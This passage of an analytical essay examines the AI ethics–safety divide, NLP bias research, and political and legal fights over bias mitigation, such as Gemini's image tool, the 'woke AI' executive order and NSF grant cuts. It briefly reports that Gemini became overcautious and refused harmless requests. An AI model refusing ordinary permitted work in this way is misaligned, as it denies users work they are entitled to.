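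*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the complaint that ethics research makes demands, such as "justice" or "inclusivity", that are too vague for engineers to carry out. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) mentions ruder criticism on both sides, with some people dismissing ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers" and others attributing bad motives to the founders of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes the online debate about existential risk as increasingly "tribal", with names like "doomer" and "accelerationist". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) warns against blaming the divide on money and competition alone, and argues that most researchers on both sides mean well.

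Papers themselves rarely show open conflict between AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, and had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged". About 26 ethics papers (1.48%) and 6 safety papers (0.34%) rejected the other field's view of the problem outright.

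"Disengagement" is a loaded term for this result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores show only that a paper didn't discuss the other field. A paper on robust image classifiers may have no reason to. The scores are also somewhat subjective. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, agreement between their scores and the model's was only moderate at first. It became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

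Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, five of them in NLP. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The separation is therefore real but, by this measure, not enormous. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used keywords from both fields, and it isn't clear how they were counted in the 83.1% figure.

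They also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are randomly shuffled, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. It arises because a few people in the network have very many co-authors.

Safety researchers may have less reason to object to bias mitigation than to any other part of ethics research. Hard debiasing consists of a few equations, so it isn't too vague to carry out. The two fields also share some methods. Karvonen and Marks, for example, reduced bias in hiring decisions by editing a model's activations, a technique from interpretability research, which is mostly associated with AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found techniques for fairness in 18% to 25% of the papers that engaged with the other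 field and in 30% of those that didn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it doesn't suggest that debiasing is what the two fields argue about.

### What may have prepared NLP

Research on bias started earlier in NLP than in computer vision. Buolamwini and Gebru cite Bolukbasi's and Caliskan's work on word embeddings, and note that only a handful of comparable studies existed for computer vision. By the time of the PULSE argument, NLP researchers could draw on several years of papers.

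NLP could also borrow ideas from neighbouring fields. Linguists study how speech varies between social groups, and psychologists already had tests for stereotypes, which Caliskan and colleagues adapted. Field and colleagues point out that people communicate stereotypes primarily through language, so an NLP researcher can study a link between "nurse" and "she" as a fact about English. English pronouns also make gender easy to measure, while Buolamwini and Gebru had to build a new collection of photographs and label each person's skin type.

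NLP researchers had also learned from labelling text that people's judgments shape the data. Field and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive if they knew the likely dialect. In another study, feminist and antiracist activists labelled offensive language differently from ordinary crowdworkers. Researchers who know such results will probably doubt any account that locates bias in "the data" but ignores the people who prepared them.

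NLP was nevertheless less open to work on race than to work on gender. Field and colleagues observe that the best-known examples of racial bias in AI came from computer vision and crime prediction. Even studies of racial bias in search engines prompted little research in the ACL community. The ease of measuring gender explains why it got so much more attention better than NLP's close ties to linguistics do, since those ties should have helped both subjects.

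### Targets, products, methods and members

The table shows whom the critics held responsible in each case and whether a commercial product was at stake. The last two rows are from NLP.

| Case | Who was criticised | Commercial product | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Microsoft, IBM and Face++ | Yes | The companies improved their programs |
| Follow-up audit | Amazon and Kairos | Yes | Amazon disputed the results, but its gap later shrank |
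| PULSE | LeCun and the program's designers | No | A public quarrel, an apology and a model card |
| NeurIPS statements | Nobody by name | No | Some backlash and a weaker rule |
| Ethics papers against AI safety | A research community | Seldom | Few replies in papers |
| Survey by Blodgett and colleagues | Authors of papers on bias | No | Many citations and few changes |
| "Stochastic Parrots" | Developers of large language models | Yes | A dispute at Google and published rebuttals |

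Companies don't always attack research that threatens their products. Microsoft and Amazon sold similar software and faced the same test from some of the same people, but only Amazon is known to have attacked the research. Disputes can also arise when no product is involved, as with PULSE, which was an academic demonstration. Still, in both cases where a company disputed the research itself, the research concerned that company's own technology.

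It seems more useful to ask who is held responsible for the bias. Much of the work on debiasing traces the problem to text that millions of strangers wrote, so a reader in NLP need not feel accused. The PULSE argument became heated when critics said that researchers were at fault. But Blodgett and colleagues also criticized other NLP researchers' work, and the response was friendly. This may be because they wrote a careful survey for a conference, while Gebru and LeCun were exchanging tweets in front of thousands of people.

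Differences in method explain little, since both fields now train neural networks on huge data sets. One of the best-known measurements of amplified gender bias, by Zhao and colleagues, came from software that labels photographs. Industry involvement is also similar: 39% of NeurIPS papers in 2020 had at least one author from a company, as did more than a third of NLP papers in 2024. The proportion of women or of Black researchers might matter more. In the Metasurvey, women were much more likely than men to consider carbon emissions a major concern, but the available studies don't compare opinions across subfields in this way.

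The cases aren't independent, either. Gebru co-wrote *Gender Shades*, argued with LeCun about PULSE and co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", so three of the seven rows involve her. Goldberg, who worked in the same subfield throughout, supported her technical point about PULSE in 2020 but criticised the different claims in "Stochastic Parrots" the next year. This suggests that what a critic claims, and about whom, matters more than the field where the argument takes place.

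### What a fair comparison would need

A comparison of subfields should include papers that nobody argued about. Researchers could draw random samples of bias studies and structural critiques from each field's conferences in the same years, and match the papers by whether they name a company, a product or a colleague. For each paper, they would record review scores, published rebuttals and any action by an employer. They would also have to check that the results didn't depend on a few famous authors.

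One could study how colleagues responded to a critique by sorting the later papers that cite it into the categories Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used. They had a language model record whether a paper endorsed, qualified, contested or merely described a claim about risk or mitigation. The samples would have to be large. Only about 0.9% of the papers they scored rejected the other field outright. If hostile responses to critiques are equally rare, 200 papers from a subfield would contain about two, far too few to show that one subfield is more hostile than another.

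## Does bias mitigation stay uncontroversial in politics and law?

NLP researchers who criticise bias mitigation mostly want it to work better. In US politics, opponents have attacked the aim itself, and the federal government has made their objection part of its rules for buying AI. European law and several American state and city rules favour mitigation.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to generate pictures of people, and about three weeks later it switched the feature off. Gemini had drawn historical figures with the wrong race, and critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*).

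In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generation to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

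Wang and colleagues later tested whether language models make much the same mistake of ignoring a difference between groups when the question depends on it. The Gemini dispute was about pictures, and more about race than gender. But it gave opponents of mitigation an example that anyone could understand at a glance, and supporters had never had one that clear from WinoBias scores.

### The order on "woke AI"

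On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It doesn't name Gemini, but the description fits. The order blames training that put "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) above accuracy, whereas Raghavan blamed tuning that failed to cover the exceptions.

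The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developer also must not deliberately build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

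The order's reach depends largely on its definition of DEI, which includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the concept of unconscious bias. On a plain reading, that covers much of the research on gender bias. A method that makes a model mention female and male engineers about equally often changes the representation of the sexes, and Caliskan and colleagues adapted their embedding test from a psychological test for unconscious associations.

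But the definition also includes discrimination by race or sex, so it would cover a model that prefers women's CVs, as several did in recent hiring studies. Removing that preference could be a way to comply. The order therefore allows some bias mitigation, but leaves officials to decide which corrections are neutral and which are ideological.

### From the order to contracts

The White House budget office, OMB, issued instructions for agencies to carry out the order on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and expires after two years unless extended. It repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

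Every vendor must supply a usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency can also ask for the results of the vendor's bias tests, including scores that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. The question-answering test BBQ makes this comparison, so a policy against "woke AI" may lead agencies to ask for one of the field's own benchmarks. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the model. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models.

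Companies objected more strongly when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. According to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, called the draft unworkable because language models produce probable answers rather than certain ones. The alliance also complained of vague standards and legal risk. Its case, as reported, didn't include a defence of debiasing. That omission is what one would expect if companies support this research only while they have little to lose by it.

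GSA then removed the list of principles from the clause. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can still ask for documents and testing methods related to the principles, and can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could use it to reject a vendor whose content they disliked.

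The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from the normal regulations, so formal rulemaking still has to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The next day the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language for the same principles and told them that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order is therefore fully in force, although its best-known contract clause is much weaker than the first drafts.

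### Fairness at the standards institute

The standards agency NIST changed its instructions to outside researchers before the order. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological*, reports that NIST removed "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of partners in its AI safety consortium. An earlier agreement had encouraged partners to look for discrimination in models' outputs, but the new one gave priority to "reducing ideological bias". Smith objected that measuring bias is ordinary science.

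In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026) lists one of them as "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". The instructions no longer include fairness, but the consortium still covers bias, a term that could include either side's complaints.

### Cancelled grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US computing research, began cancelling grants in April 2025. NSF (2025), its statement of priorities, lists DEI and misinformation among the subjects of the cancelled grants and rules out appeals. The agency still allows research on groups such as women if the group is "intrinsic to the research question" and the work isn't about participation in science. A study of how translators render "doctor" would seem to qualify, though it would also have to fit the agency's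 priorities.

By November 2025 NSF had ended nearly 2,000 grants and reinstated 420, according to figures from the tracking project Grant Witness cited in The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than 1bn* (2025). Nobody seems to have published a count of the NLP projects among them. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reports that one cancelled grant went to a computer scientist studying how AI could reduce bias in medical information. Two others funded GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for women. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) notes that NSF had approved the project's latest annual report only weeks before cancelling the grants.

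According to *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs*, an article on the conservative news site Campus Reform, a text analysis found words such as "diverse" or "equitable" in nearly 90% of the cancelled grants and about half of the surviving ones. Using such a word therefore can't have been enough for the agency to cancel a grant.

The affected NLP projects would be hard to count exactly. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that the agency hadn't updated its public list of terminated grants since June 2025 and that suspensions don't appear in the public records at all. Mass cancellations had stopped by May 2026, but that month Grant Witness found the first outright termination since the previous year, apparently aimed at a diversity topic. In April, NSF had also suspended 18 grants at Berkeley over alleged foreign funding, including two that it had cancelled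 in 2025 and a court had restored.

### Laws that require or permit correction

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include software for hiring and credit scoring.

To measure bias against a group, a developer needs to know who belongs to it, but EU data protection law normally forbids processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception where such data are "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias in a high-risk system. The developer must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access, share the data with no one else, and delete them once the bias is corrected.

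Sex isn't one of the specially protected categories, so a developer who only compares men with women doesn't need the exception. The exception matters for gender bias when gender combines with ethnicity, as in *Gender Shades*, and probably for transgender people, whose records may reveal health information.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to extend the exception to all AI systems and models and to the organisations that use them, and to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 seems to have kept the wider scope but restored the stricter test. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. European developers are therefore allowed to correct bias now, but most of the obligation to do so has not yet taken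 effect.

In the United States, the main rules on automated hiring come from states and cities:

| Rule | What it does | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Requires a yearly independent bias audit and a public summary of the results | July 2023 |
| California civil rights regulations | Apply discrimination law to automated hiring and let bias testing count as evidence in an employer's defence | October 2025 |
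| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | Bans the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, and requires notice | January 2026 |

The New York audit compares groups' selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software. For a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits on the websites of only 18, although some of the others may not have been using software the law covers.

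Federal law also limits how an employer may correct bias. Since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting test scores, or setting different pass marks, by race or sex. A company whose software selects too few women can't lower the pass mark for them. Training a model to ignore gender is probably safer, though few courts have considered the question.

The Trump administration has opposed some of these rules too. In April 2025 the president told agencies to give low priority to cases in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group, although applicants can still sue. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In that order he singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force models to produce false results. Colorado had already postponed the law's start date.

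### Whose values?

The best argument against mitigation is that a few companies settle contested questions for everyone who uses their products, usually without telling them. People who asked Gemini for a picture of a Viking hadn't asked for a range of ethnicities and couldn't see the tuning that produced one. Readers who disagree with a newspaper's politics can compare it with another paper, but a chatbot's answers come with no stated editorial line. There is also some evidence that chatbots' answers lean left. In a Washington Post test described by 商傳媒, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time, both sides 47% of the time, and never the right-leaning side alone.

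The best counterargument is that no model is free of values. People chose and filtered its training text, and those who wrote that text had opinions about which work suits men and women. A user whose translator renders a gender-neutral Basque word for "doctor" as masculine didn't ask for that either, and the translator doesn't indicate that it guessed. Appealing to "truthfulness" doesn't settle such cases. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that the criteria for truthfulness and political bias are themselves open to dispute, so federal contracts become a way to discipline developers whose models engage with social identity for progressive ends.

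The second argument shows that leaving a model alone is a choice, but not that every correction is good. The first argument is strongest where the model can get a fact wrong, as with the Vikings, and much weaker where the user's request leaves the matter open. In open cases, a developer can often avoid deciding for the user, as Google Translate does when it gives both a masculine and a feminine version. The executive order seems to allow this, since it permits judgments that users request or can readily see. Most debiasing methods in the literature don't offer this option, because they change the model without showing users.

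### Rozado's overlooked biases

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, complained that the field looks for bias selectively. In a 2020 PLOS ONE study, he measured how closely popular word embeddings associated different groups with positive and negative words. He confirmed the known bias against African American names, but his results for gender were mixed and often the reverse of what earlier papers had reported. The embeddings also had negative associations with boys, old people, the working and middle classes, Muslims, the non-religious and political conservatives. Rozado suggested that researchers had missed these partly because of shared blind spots, and he doubted that all of the associations should be called "bias".

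The literature supports part of this. Gupta and colleagues found far more papers on gender than on age. Gender is easy to measure, which explains some of the imbalance, but not why researchers who were already counting pronouns seldom asked whether men fared worse.

One reply is that a negative association isn't in itself a harm. "Old" may sit near unpleasant words because people write about old age and illness together, and Blodgett and colleagues would ask who suffers from that and how. That is a fair question, but many papers on women and occupations don't answer it either. Another reply is that the field has since studied political bias. In 2023, ACL gave a best-paper award to Shangbin Feng and colleagues, who traced political leanings from training text into language models and then into detectors of hate speech and misinformation.

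Rozado's later work has met more specific criticism. In 2024 he reported that most of 24 conversational models scored left of centre on 11 political questionnaires. Paul Röttger and colleagues argued the same year that such questionnaires are a poor guide, because models answer differently when they don't have to pick a listed option. Merzlyakova and colleagues found the same problem with gender questions. This problem makes any exact placement of a model on a political scale less reliable, though the Washington Post's result makes it hard to dismiss the lean altogether.

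### Have researchers changed their topics or wording?

The best evidence comes from economics. In early 2025 newspapers published lists of words that federal agencies were reportedly flagging in grants, including "women", "diversity" and "bias". NSF denies having such a list. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) compares economists at US universities that get a large share of their research money from the federal government with those at universities that get a smaller share. It uses 28,081 working papers, which economists post before peer review, so changes in behaviour show up quickly.

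After the lists appeared, the share of papers using a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. About half of the decline came from papers mainly about one of these subjects, so researchers weren't only rewording their abstracts. The decline also wasn't confined to papers that acknowledged federal funding, which is why Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains it better than lost grants. The effect is modest, and it was smaller still and not statistically significant when they classified authors by their own university instead of their whole team's.

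In medicine, the government directly asked for changes in wording. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) describes March 2025 guidance from the National Institutes of Health that required removing "DEI language" even from awards that didn't support DEI activities. A court struck down the directives that June, and the Supreme Court left that part of the ruling in place. In December, the agency introduced software that reportedly checks applications for at least 235 terms.

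*Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* reports that publications on diversity in software engineering rose for years and then suddenly declined. It attributes the decline to researchers who changed direction to keep their funding, but it has no comparison group like the one in the economics study.

No similar decline has appeared in NLP. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) counted the papers on fairness and bias at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology, and found 6 in 2024, 7 in 2025 and 6 in 2026. Shrestha and colleagues found about as many papers on AI bias in 2025 as in 2024, and submissions to the workshop on gender bias rose sharply that year. But these counts include authors worldwide, so growth elsewhere could hide a retreat by some American researchers, and a grant from 2022 may have funded a paper published in 2025. NLP researchers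 post much of their work before review, so someone could repeat the economists' comparison with NLP papers and look for changes in wording as well as in number.
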